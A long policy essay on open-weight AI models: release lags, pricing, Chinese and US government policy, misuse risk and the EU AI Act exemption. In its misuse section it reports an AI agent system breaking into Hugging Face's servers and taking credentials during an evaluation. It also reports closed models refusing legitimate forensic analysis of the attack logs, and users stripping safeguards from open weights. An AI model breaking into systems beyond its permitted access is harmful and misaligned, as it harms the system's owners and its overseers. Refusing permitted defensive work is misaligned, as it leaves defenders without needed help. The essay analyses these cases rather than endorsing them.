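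Open developers have unreleased models too. Z.ai planned two weeks of tests with security partners before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The lag between what the laboratories have internally is therefore

public lag + closed laboratory's delay − open laboratory's delay

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the public lag was 64 days. If Fable 5.1 also waited 114 days, and Moonshot's only delay was its 12 days of paid access, the internal lag was 166 days, or five and a half months. The true figure is probably lower, because Moonshot must have finished training some time before it began selling access, and an update such as Fable 5.1 may need less testing than a new model.

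An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, but it can help its developer build the next one. Leading laboratories use their own models to write code and run experiments. Their followers do the same with models they can rent or download, so the leader gains only the extra speed its private model provides over those. Suppose, for illustration, that a private model makes research 50% faster and the best model available to followers makes it 30% faster. A follower then needs almost 14 months to do what the leader does in 12, and falls nearly two months further behind each year. The gap could grow faster if each private model sped up work on an even better one. But experiments still require chips, which limits how much faster research can get.

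Other factors help followers catch up. Once a laboratory has released a new kind of model, others know that it can be done and can work out how. Competition also shortens the time that laboratories keep their advances hidden. Cloutier and colleagues find that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. Lambert adds that Chinese laboratories build openly on each other's methods, while American ones mostly exchange ideas in private conversations.

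Lambert also suggests why far richer laboratories have not pulled away. Performance may rise by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in computing power, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would stay a fixed distance behind, however much both spent. In February he expected open models to remain six to nine months behind, and thought they would need a fundamental breakthrough to take the lead, such as training that costs a hundredth as much.

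These forces have roughly balanced so far, but most of that record comes from before models could do much research. It also predates the chip rule and the distillation defences of autumn 2026, both of which should slow the followers.

### What a lag is worth

Distillation hurts a closed developer by shortening the time before a rival matches its model, and the same reasoning puts a price on the lag. Suppose the developer earns a premium (profit above running costs) of *m* a month until an open model catches up after *L* months. It recovers a training cost of *F* if

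*m* × *L* ≥ *F*

A hypothetical model costs $600 million to train and earns a premium of $150 million a month until an open model matches it. If the lag is six months, the developer makes a $300 million profit, but if it is three months, the developer loses $150 million. To break even with the shorter lag, the developer would have to raise the premium to $200 million a month or cut the training cost to $450 million.

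The premium doesn't usually vanish at parity, because some customers keep paying for a closed model's tools, guarantees and familiarity. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes a related distinction between the lag in release dates and the time people need to switch to a substitute. If the developer keeps a share *r* of the premium until it retires the model after *T* months, its profit is

*m* × [*L* + *r*(*T* − *L*)] − *F*

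The table shows the profit in millions of dollars.

| Share of premium kept after parity | 6-month lag, 12-month life | 3-month lag, 12-month life | 3-month lag, 6-month life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +300 | −150 | −150 |
| 25% | +525 | +188 | −38 |
| 50% | +750 | +525 | +75 |

If open models lag by three months, a model sold for a year breaks even if it keeps 11% of its premium, while one replaced after six months has to keep a third. A six-month life is more realistic, since most of Anthropic's recent revenue has come from models less than six months old.

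List prices suggest how much more some customers pay to stay with closed models. AISI found that, on hacking tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. That is a large premium for equal results, although we can't tell from the prices how many customers pay it.

The premium can also start to shrink before an open model catches up, because a slightly weaker one is good enough for many jobs. A closed model often catches up first. If OpenAI and Anthropic release a new model every 51 days between them, a closed rival may match a leading model before Moonshot does. But two closed laboratories can both charge well above their costs, which is harder once hosts compete to sell an equally good open model.

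## What the American and Chinese governments want from open weights

A government can benefit from an open-weight model even if it loses money for its developer, for example when local factories use the model or foreign programmers come to rely on it. China encourages its companies to publish weights, though it has begun to set limits. The United States wants other countries to use American models, but its officials disagree about how freely Americans should be able to use Chinese ones.

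### What China gains

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for open-source AI and also for security and control. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government hasn't decided how to balance the two. The government could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, so officials evidently thought the risks of releasing Kimi K3 were acceptable.

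Free model weights speed up AI adoption in China. The State Council's "AI+" programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, transport and public administration, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that ministries, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on classified data, without a supplier that could cut them off.

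China also hopes for influence abroad. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises developing countries better access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that take up Chinese open models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that accompany them, though it's hard to see how model weights would bring this about. Webster makes the more modest claim that people who build on Qwen may think better of China and buy more from its cloud companies.

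Open weights also help China cope with its shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Foreign hosts can serve customers that Chinese laboratories lack the chips to serve, and Chinese chip makers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights they have. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a congressional commission's report, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users.

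Openness also brings in customers who distrust Chinese companies. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company couldn't enter the American market without openness, because "people just don't accept your API". *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) suggests a more hostile motive, to undermine the revenue of American laboratories.

Beijing doesn't seem to dictate whether Chinese companies release their weights. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed course after seeing the attention DeepSeek R1 received. ByteDance still keeps its Doubao models closed. Chinese media reported an argument inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish all the weights and managers who cared more about API revenue.

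### State funds, vouchers and data centres

The Chinese government supports AI companies in several ways, including funds and vouchers for computing power. The fund sizes below come from Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, and the voucher totals come from Notebookcheck's *China expands AI subsidies with computing power vouchers to boost SME adoption* and Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*.

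| Instrument | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Industry Investment Fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Young companies across the AI supply chain |
| National venture capital guidance fund (2025) | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | Regional funds for AI, chips, biotechnology and other priorities |
| "Big Fund", third phase (2024) | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Chip makers and their suppliers |
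| Compute vouchers in Shanghai | About 600 million yuan ($84 million) | Part of companies' bills for rented chips |
| Compute vouchers in Chengdu | 100 million yuan | The same, for research institutions |

The vouchers are too small to matter much to a leading laboratory. A single organisation can get 1 million to 10 million yuan a year, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Z.ai spent almost 12 million yuan a day on research and development in the first half of 2026, so the largest voucher would have covered less than a day of that spending. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) concludes that vouchers can help to train small, specialised models but not large ones.

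China has also promoted huge computing clusters in its western provinces, where electricity is cheap. Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data centres in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside those provinces. Wang reports that many sites have since stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and that developers have scrapped over 100 projects.

We can't tell from these totals how much state support lowers the price of any one model. RedMonk names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as companies that state funds help to subsidise, but doesn't say how much each received. When the support is an investment, the subsidy is only the return the state gives up, not the full amount invested. If a state fund puts $100 million into a laboratory and accepts a return five percentage points lower than a private investor would, the subsidy is $5 million a year. If the laboratory sells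 50 trillion tokens a year and passes on the whole benefit, its price falls by 10 cents per million tokens.

The actual terms can be harsher, because national funds pass their money through regional funds and private investors, who add their own conditions. Wang finds that more than 80% of Chinese venture deals let investors demand their money back with interest if the company misses a target, such as going public by a set date.

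Competition also helps explain the low prices. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, and the price war between their developers cut API prices by more than 90%. State money probably helped create so many competitors, but nobody can calculate its effect on token prices from the size of a fund.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft covers the unpublished weights, source code and training methods of advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model needs to meet only one of three thresholds to be covered.

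| Threshold | Chinese models that met it in October |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations of training | None; the largest training runs were about a fifth of that |
| 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| World's top ten in performance, use, safety or another measure | Depends on who does the ranking |

Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), adds to the size threshold a condition that the model's training included "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

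China's draft export controls on AI technology treat open-source releases leniently. They exempt technology that is already public, so they would not cover Kimi K3's published weights. The commerce ministry promises automatic licences for new exports that involve open-source development, which let a company go ahead once it has registered (Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs.

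Hosting agreements could be harder. Running a covered model on foreign hardware would count as an export, and licences would be automatic only if the Chinese provider owned the hardware. Moonshot might therefore need Beijing's permission for an American cloud to offer a new model before its weights were public.

It is less clear whether uploading weights to Hugging Face counts as an export. An interim rule that took effect immediately requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. If so, the government would learn of important releases beforehand and could delay them. The rule has not stopped such releases so far, since Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

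Some Chinese scholars want stricter limits. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers only notify the government about basic models, undergo a security assessment for frontier models, and as a rule not publish technology that bears on national security. The October draft resembles this proposal in separating advanced models from ordinary ones, but it still lets companies publish the advanced ones.

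### Washington's conflicting aims

American officials want other countries to build on American models, and releasing weights for free is the easiest way to achieve this. But Chinese laboratories can download the same weights. Restricting Chinese models in the United States would shield American laboratories from cheap competitors, but it would also deprive American start-ups of models they build on.

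The US government has shown the same hesitation over exporting weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, but not weights already public. The Trump administration rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. As of August 2026, Cheung and Wang had found no replacement rule.

In 2025 the Trump administration also considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and circulated draft supply-chain rules. Security officials discussed a public warning. The White House considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports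 that officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all these ideas.

### Kimi K3 and the letter of 24 July

Within days of Kimi K3's launch on 16 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, as well as sanctions, according to RedMonk. Some officials who had blocked earlier restrictions had left the government by then, but the administration was still divided. According to a summary on the news site fast-feed, parts of the White House wanted stricter controls, while the Commerce Department thought they were unworkable.

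David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, publicly took the other side on 19 July, writing that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' unnamed sources said that every three to five months these laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any talks with officials about banning Chinese open models.

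That week the administration began to treat open weights and distillation as separate issues. Kratsios defended open models and ordinary distillation but condemned large-scale, covert copying of American technology. Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

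An association of small start-ups argued against a ban two days after officials floated it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" two days after that. The early signatories included Dell, Hugging Face, IBM, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Mistral and Y Combinator. Google and OpenAI joined a day later, and 235 companies had signed within about a week. A longer list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Uber, Spotify and Dropbox, but not Anthropic.

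The letter argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from being locked in to one provider. It accepts that nobody can recall published weights, but says defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". It also distinguishes ordinary distillation from unlawful copying, much as Kratsios did.

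The letter never mentions China, so companies could sign it without defending Kimi K3. That may be why OpenAI signed, even though it competes with Moonshot and had complained to Congress about distillation.

Anthropic has consistently said that its main concern about open-weight models is misuse, because people can run them without safeguards. RedMonk reports this as the company's general position, not as its explanation for leaving its name off the letter.

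In early August the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which developers can submit closed models for government review before release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). Officials were still negotiating separately over Chinese models. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models".

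### The arguments and the interests behind them

| Who | Position on the letter | Argument | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Published it | Open models spread AI through the whole economy | Sells chips to almost everyone who runs them |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Signed | Customers should control their data and avoid lock-in | Sell hosting for open models, and closed models too |
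| Fireworks, Together AI | Signed | Companies should not pay frontier prices for every task | Have little to sell without open weights |
| OpenAI | Signed | Openness is good, but unlawful copying is not | Sells closed models; publishes weaker open ones |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Anyone can misuse open models without safeguards | Sells closed models that open ones undercut |

Each company's argument serves its own interest, so pointing out self-interest does not settle who is right. Sacks, who accused the closed laboratories of seeking protection, is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists back many start-ups that would pay more for AI without Chinese models.

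A company's actions are better evidence of its sincerity when they cost it money. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, which supports the view that the company's fear of misuse is real. But a ban on Chinese models would cost Anthropic nothing and probably bring it customers. Microsoft and Amazon have mixed interests because both resell closed models that open ones undercut, so their signatures are slightly better evidence than Nvidia's that customers want open weights.

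### From threats to bills

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had put no Chinese laboratory on the Entity List over distillation. Z.ai is already on the list for other reasons, yet Amazon still sells GLM-5.3 and reportedly shares the revenue with Z.ai. This suggests that a listing does not effectively cut off American access, although Axios says it would.

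In November, officials discussed a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). This would discourage use by embarrassing companies instead of banning the models.

Congress has considered both promoting American models and excluding Chinese ones. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, introduced on 27 August, would have the Commerce Department support the use of American open models by identifying barriers and working with companies. The department would also publicise the risks of Chinese open models (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). The bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce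 Subcommittee* (2026)).

The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Private companies could still use Chinese models.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report with 12 recommendations, summarised in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and have the government help build American alternatives.

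Neither bill has much time left. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and that bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress begins in January. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Support for restricting Chinese AI crosses party lines, so similar bills may well return.

### Are Chinese releases price dumping?

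In trade law, dumping means exporting a product for less than its price at home or, when the home price can't be used for comparison, for less than its full cost. Published weights are free in both China and the United States, so they don't meet the first definition. They are priced below what they cost to train, but so are Google's Gemma and Amazon's Ergo. RedMonk concludes that the definition fits open weights no better than it fits open-source software.

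Selling access is a better candidate because it has a price. The House chairmen say that leading Chinese developers are bearing heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* reports that the chairmen also found American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones (Uren, 2026). The difference in the final bill can be smaller if the cheaper model uses more tokens, as Kimi K3's long answers showed.

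Z.ai's gross profit counts against the charge, because it means the company's losses came from research. Investors were funding that research, as they did for years at American laboratories. American hosts also sell Chinese models cheaply while paying for their own chips and electricity, so Chinese computing subsidies cannot explain those prices. The subsidies may have helped pay for the training, which the hosts get for free.

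The chairmen also believe that China will raise prices once customers are dependent, and they point to the new licences that require large companies to negotiate. This would work only if rivals left the market. Anthropic is still growing quickly, and Meta and Amazon have recently published strong models of their own. Chinese laboratories also compete with each other, and older weights will remain free. Moonshot charges less for Kimi K3.1 Pro than it did for Kimi K3, which is the opposite of what the chairmen expect.

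Wang's account of Chinese industrial policy is more persuasive. State money draws too many companies into a favoured industry, a price war ruins most of them, and the survivors export at prices foreigners struggle to match. About 500 Chinese electric-vehicle companies started between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed. In 2025 one of the survivors, BYD, sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. A similar process could hurt American developers of open models even if no Chinese company sold below cost.

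Wang suggests that countries limit access to their markets if they want to prevent this. Brookings draws the opposite lesson from electric vehicles, arguing that high American tariffs left buyers with higher prices and less choice while Chinese makers won customers elsewhere. Limits would also be harder to enforce on models than on cars, which have to pass through a port, because anyone who already has the weights can copy them.

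### Do downloaded weights create dependence?

The House chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that models could be worse because companies can adapt and rename them, which makes them hard to trace, and because replacing one can take months.

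The comparison works better for APIs than for downloaded weights. A company that sends requests to Moonshot's servers can lose access overnight, but one that runs Kimi K3 on its own hardware can keep using it whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government does, and needs no spare parts or updates from China. Chinese legal scholars use the same reasoning to recommend open weights to their own government. They argue that even a domestic supplier of a closed model could cut off its users, and that only users who hold the weights are safe from this.

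However, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Chinese laboratories stopped releasing weights, American users could keep the models they had, but would need another source of better ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. Losing Chinese releases would therefore set back a company that wants the strongest open model by roughly three months at first, and the company would also have to do the work of switching. In July the gap was probably wider, because Meta and Amazon had not yet released their strongest open models.

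Switching models is most expensive for the companies that have adapted theirs the most. If Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, moved its Composer models from Kimi K2.5 to an American base, it could reuse its data and tests but would have to repeat the expensive further training. Airbnb told the House investigators that open-weight models offered it "full flexibility" and that closed ones were limited. If Airbnb adapts a closed model instead, it depends on an American supplier that can withdraw the model or raise its price.

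A company can run a model itself and still not know everything its developer trained it to do, which is a different kind of dependence. Uren finds the House report vague on this hidden behaviour and notes that undetected problems are possible in any AI system. DoorDash told the investigators that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered its files. Checking the files cannot reveal what a model learned in training, but limiting its actions can reduce the damage if it misbehaves.

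Uren thinks the greater danger is that American laboratories fail to compete because Chinese models are good enough and much cheaper. A ban would not solve that problem unless American companies had a comparable alternative, so he prefers the report's proposal to build up American open models.

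## Misuse, and the laws that treat open models differently

A developer that publishes weights gets the publicity, hosting fees and other rewards of release. If a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients suffer the harm. Economists call this an external cost, and expect companies to do too much of anything that causes one. That prediction is less certain for open weights than for a polluting factory, because outsiders also get most of the benefits. Competition between hosts lowers the prices their customers pay.

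Releasing a model makes society better off if

developer's profit + benefit to everyone else > added harm

but a developer that cares only about money considers only its own profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that release earns the developer $50 million and saves users $400 million. If it raises the chance of a $10 billion attack by one percentage point, the expected harm is $100 million and society gains $350 million. If it raises the chance by ten points, society loses $550 million, and the developer still earns its $50 million. The opposite mistake is also possible, when a developer keeps a harmless model closed because release would cost it money.

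Only added harm counts, meaning harm beyond what criminals could do with closed models, older open ones and ordinary tools.

The developer of a closed model can limit the damage after release. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned them and strengthened its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor copies that run on other people's hardware, or recall them if it misjudged the danger. Users can also alter the weights to remove the model's safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that this makes the safeguards "effectively meaningless".

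### Evidence of added risk

Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. This offers limited reassurance about open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic can see and report on how people misuse their models, but no one can similarly observe how people use private copies of open models.

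The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days examining open models on computers that anyone could reach over the internet. They could read the operator's standing instructions for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm, as Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports. In hundreds of cases, someone had deliberately removed the safeguards. The study did not measure how many attacks followed or whether the same people could have used other tools. It also missed any criminals whose machines were not publicly reachable.

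The evidence on hacking ability is stronger. Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix before users receive the update, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The report does not cover criminal use of the model.

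The same month brought so many disclosures of critical software flaws that people called it "Black October". In response, Lambert (2026) re-examined his support for open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* His best guess was that work to patch the internet had sped up, and he thought reports of overstretched security teams looked like "the system working". The disclosures are weak evidence about open weights in particular, because closed models can also find flaws and are generally better at it.

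For biology, the public evidence comes mostly from developers' own tests. Meta found that Muse Spark's chemical and biological capabilities were likely "high risk" before it added safeguards. It called the model "not suitable for open sourcing" and released it as a closed model. The model card for Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, which is small enough to run on a laptop, rates its risk in this area as moderate or lower.

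RedMonk notes that people who want to build a biological weapon face large practical barriers that hackers do not. Zuckerberg says that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. But if that is mostly because they lacked the skill, the past may not predict what they will do once a model supplies it.

### Defenders, accidents and time to prepare

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need capable models too, and their best example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI agent system broke into the company's servers and took several credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff needed a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened. Closed models blocked the requests because the records were full of attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware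 and finished in hours what would usually take days. They also did not have to send the records, or the credentials mentioned in them, to another company.

Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. The developer of a closed model could give trusted security teams a less restricted version, which would solve part of the problem. But a company under attack may have no time to apply for access, and it would still have to send sensitive data to a supplier.

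The attack also shows that closed models can cause harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed five days later that the attack had happened during an evaluation of its own models. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the accident, but it left OpenAI able to investigate and restrain the models afterwards.

Another reply is that open models trail closed ones in hacking by several months, which gives defenders time to prepare. This works only if defenders can use the stronger closed models in the meantime and act before open models catch up. Many software flaws can be fixed within months, but in a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that biology is different. He worried that a capable model could quickly help someone weaponise a pandemic virus, while defences would take years to build even in the best case. If he is right, a six-month lag helps defenders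 far more against hackers than against bioterrorists.

Some supporters consider concentrated control a danger in itself. Lambert lists it among the main reasons people want open models, and Zuckerberg centres his case on it. Zuckerberg also claims that governments' greater compute would keep criminals in check. That is plausible for finding flaws in code, where more compute allows more searching, but less so for manufacturing vaccines. Open weights also leave most of the world's chips with the same few companies. Still, concentrated power is a negative externality of keeping models closed, and nobody has a good estimate of its size either.

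### Limits based on measured capability

Amodei opposes banning American companies from using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. Anthropic instead wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. Amodei says the tests would work only if they were global, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons.

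Closed laboratories stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out. Even a test that applies the same rules to everyone could be harder for open developers to pass, because a closed developer can count monitoring and account bans among its safeguards. That is fair if the test measures a real difference in risk, so it matters who sets the thresholds. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks that thresholds are the right structure but that AI laboratories should not set them alone.

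Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sorts models into three risk levels: moderate or lower, high, and critical. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that reduce its risk to moderate before release. For open-weight models, Meta tests these safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model.

Meta's hacking assessment starts with simple challenges. A model gets the lowest rating if it solves less than 75% of them in every category, with ten attempts at each. A model that succeeds on only 13% of single attempts would reach 75% over ten independent attempts. Meta tests models above that level on realistic networks and real software. A working attack on a critical flaw in a popular program is one sign of high risk. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox may come close to that, though it could use the published fixes to find the flaws. Meta's thresholds don't bind Z.ai, which is a good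 reason to prefer a common rule.

Muse Spark Open passed Meta's release criteria after extra safety training, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance*. Given the earlier rating of Muse Spark, it matters a great deal whether that training still works after users retrain the model.

Zuckerberg also proposes that laboratories give the government copies of new models during training, so that it can strengthen critical systems before release. For biological and chemical threats, he would focus on controlling physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge.

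Independent researchers have focused more on what happens after release. RUSI wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before serious criminals routinely use such models. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that laboratories are not responsible for every misuse but have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harm and provide tools to reduce it. If courts made developers pay for failing in that duty, developers would bear some of the cost that misuse imposes on others. But victims would have to show which model an attacker used, and might have to collect from a company in another country.

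### The EU AI Act's exemption

The European Union's AI Act gives developers of open models lighter duties unless the models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Article 53 normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for businesses that build on the model. The Act exempts open-source developers from both duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

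To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but it does not have to publish the training data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use, cap the number of users or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

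The developer must also not monetise the model. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a bar on any monetised product, but the Commission's guidelines allow a developer to sell optional services as long as people can use the model freely without them.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption whatever its licence, according to TechCentral.ie. Its developer must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Publishing weights gives users much of the information that documentation would, which is a reason to excuse open developers from paperwork, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safer. The Act's preamble says developers may find it harder to meet their duties after an open-source release.

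The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, although the Commission can also designate models below this threshold. A common estimate of training operations multiplies the parameters used for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so it would pass the threshold after about 40 trillion training tokens.

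The table applies the conditions to GLM-5.2, which has the MIT licence, and Kimi K3, which has a revenue gate.

| Condition | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may use, change and redistribute it | Yes | No, large hosts need an agreement |
| Weights and information about use are public | Yes | Yes |
| The model itself is free | Yes, Z.ai's paid API is optional | Not necessarily for large hosts |
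| No systemic risk | Depends on its training compute and capabilities | Probably fails |
| **Exempt?** | Only if it has no systemic risk | No |

If both models pose systemic risk, GLM-5.2's more permissive licence gives Z.ai no legal advantage under the Act. The exemption therefore mainly benefits developers who release small and mid-sized models under permissive licences.

### How the definition of "open source" changes what developers release

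Qiu and colleagues use a mathematical model to study how developers respond when a regulator changes the definition of open source. A developer has an AI model with performance *α*₀ and chooses the AI model's openness, *ω*, from 0 to 1. A specialist company then fine-tunes it to performance *α*₁. The regulator counts the AI model as open if *ω* is at least *θ*, and otherwise charges the developer a penalty, *p*. In the EU, the penalty would be the cost of the duties that open developers are exempt from.

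Before the developer decides, the two companies agree on *δ*, the developer's share of revenue from closed access. The specialist then improves performance by

*α*₁ − *α*₀ = *ω*[1 − *δ*(1 − *ω*) − *cω*] ÷ 2

where *c* is the cost of running the AI model. If *δ* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.01, raising openness from 0.2 to 0.6 increases the improvement from 0.06 to 0.24. A more open AI model is cheaper to adapt, and the specialist keeps more of the revenue.

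The developer's payoff is

[*εω* + *δ*(1 − *ω*)]*α*₁ − *α*₀*ω* − *cα*₁(1 − *ω*) − *p*

with the penalty *p* charged only if *ω* is below *θ*. The first term is revenue plus the reputation gained from openness, whose strength is *ε*. The second is the cost of preparing a release, including documentation and safety work, and the third is the cost of hosting.

The table compares a weak and a strong AI model, with *c* at 0.01 and *ε* at 0.1. The figures for the case without a rule come from Qiu and colleagues. The others come from applying their formulas to a threshold of 0.5, with a penalty large enough to make the developer comply. The companies choose the revenue split that maximises the product of their payoffs.

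| | Weak, no rule | Weak, with rule | Strong, no rule | Strong, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting performance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Performance after fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

For the weak AI model, the rule makes both companies better off. They would like to agree on an open release, but once they have settled the split, the developer would earn more by closing the AI model. A penalty of about 0.02 is enough to remove that incentive. For the strong AI model, the penalty has to be about 0.88 because the developer gives up much more by opening it. The rule then costs the developer far more than the specialist gains.

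If the penalty is too low for the threshold, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both companies worse off and makes nothing more open. If both the penalty and the threshold are very high, the developer may withdraw from the market. In the openness trap, by contrast, the developer complies but raises its price. Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators should adjust thresholds and penalties as models improve.

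The developer's large loss depends on the assumption that better AI models cost more to release openly. In the example, preparing the strong model for release costs 0.5. Without that cost, its developer would also gain from the rule. In practice, uploading finished weights is cheap, but testing a powerful model against people who might retrain it can be expensive.

The EU's penalty is probably too small to change much for a company like Moonshot. If Moonshot dropped Kimi K3's revenue gate, it would lose fees from large hosts, and the exemption, even if available, would spare it only some documentation.

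Qiu and colleagues also assume that more openness and better performance are generally good for society, and they leave out safety risks. These assumptions are reasonable for a model that helps a shop answer customers' questions. But if a model can turn security fixes into attacks, a rule that increases openness and fine-tuning could also increase harm to third parties, and the companies' payoffs would not reflect that harm.
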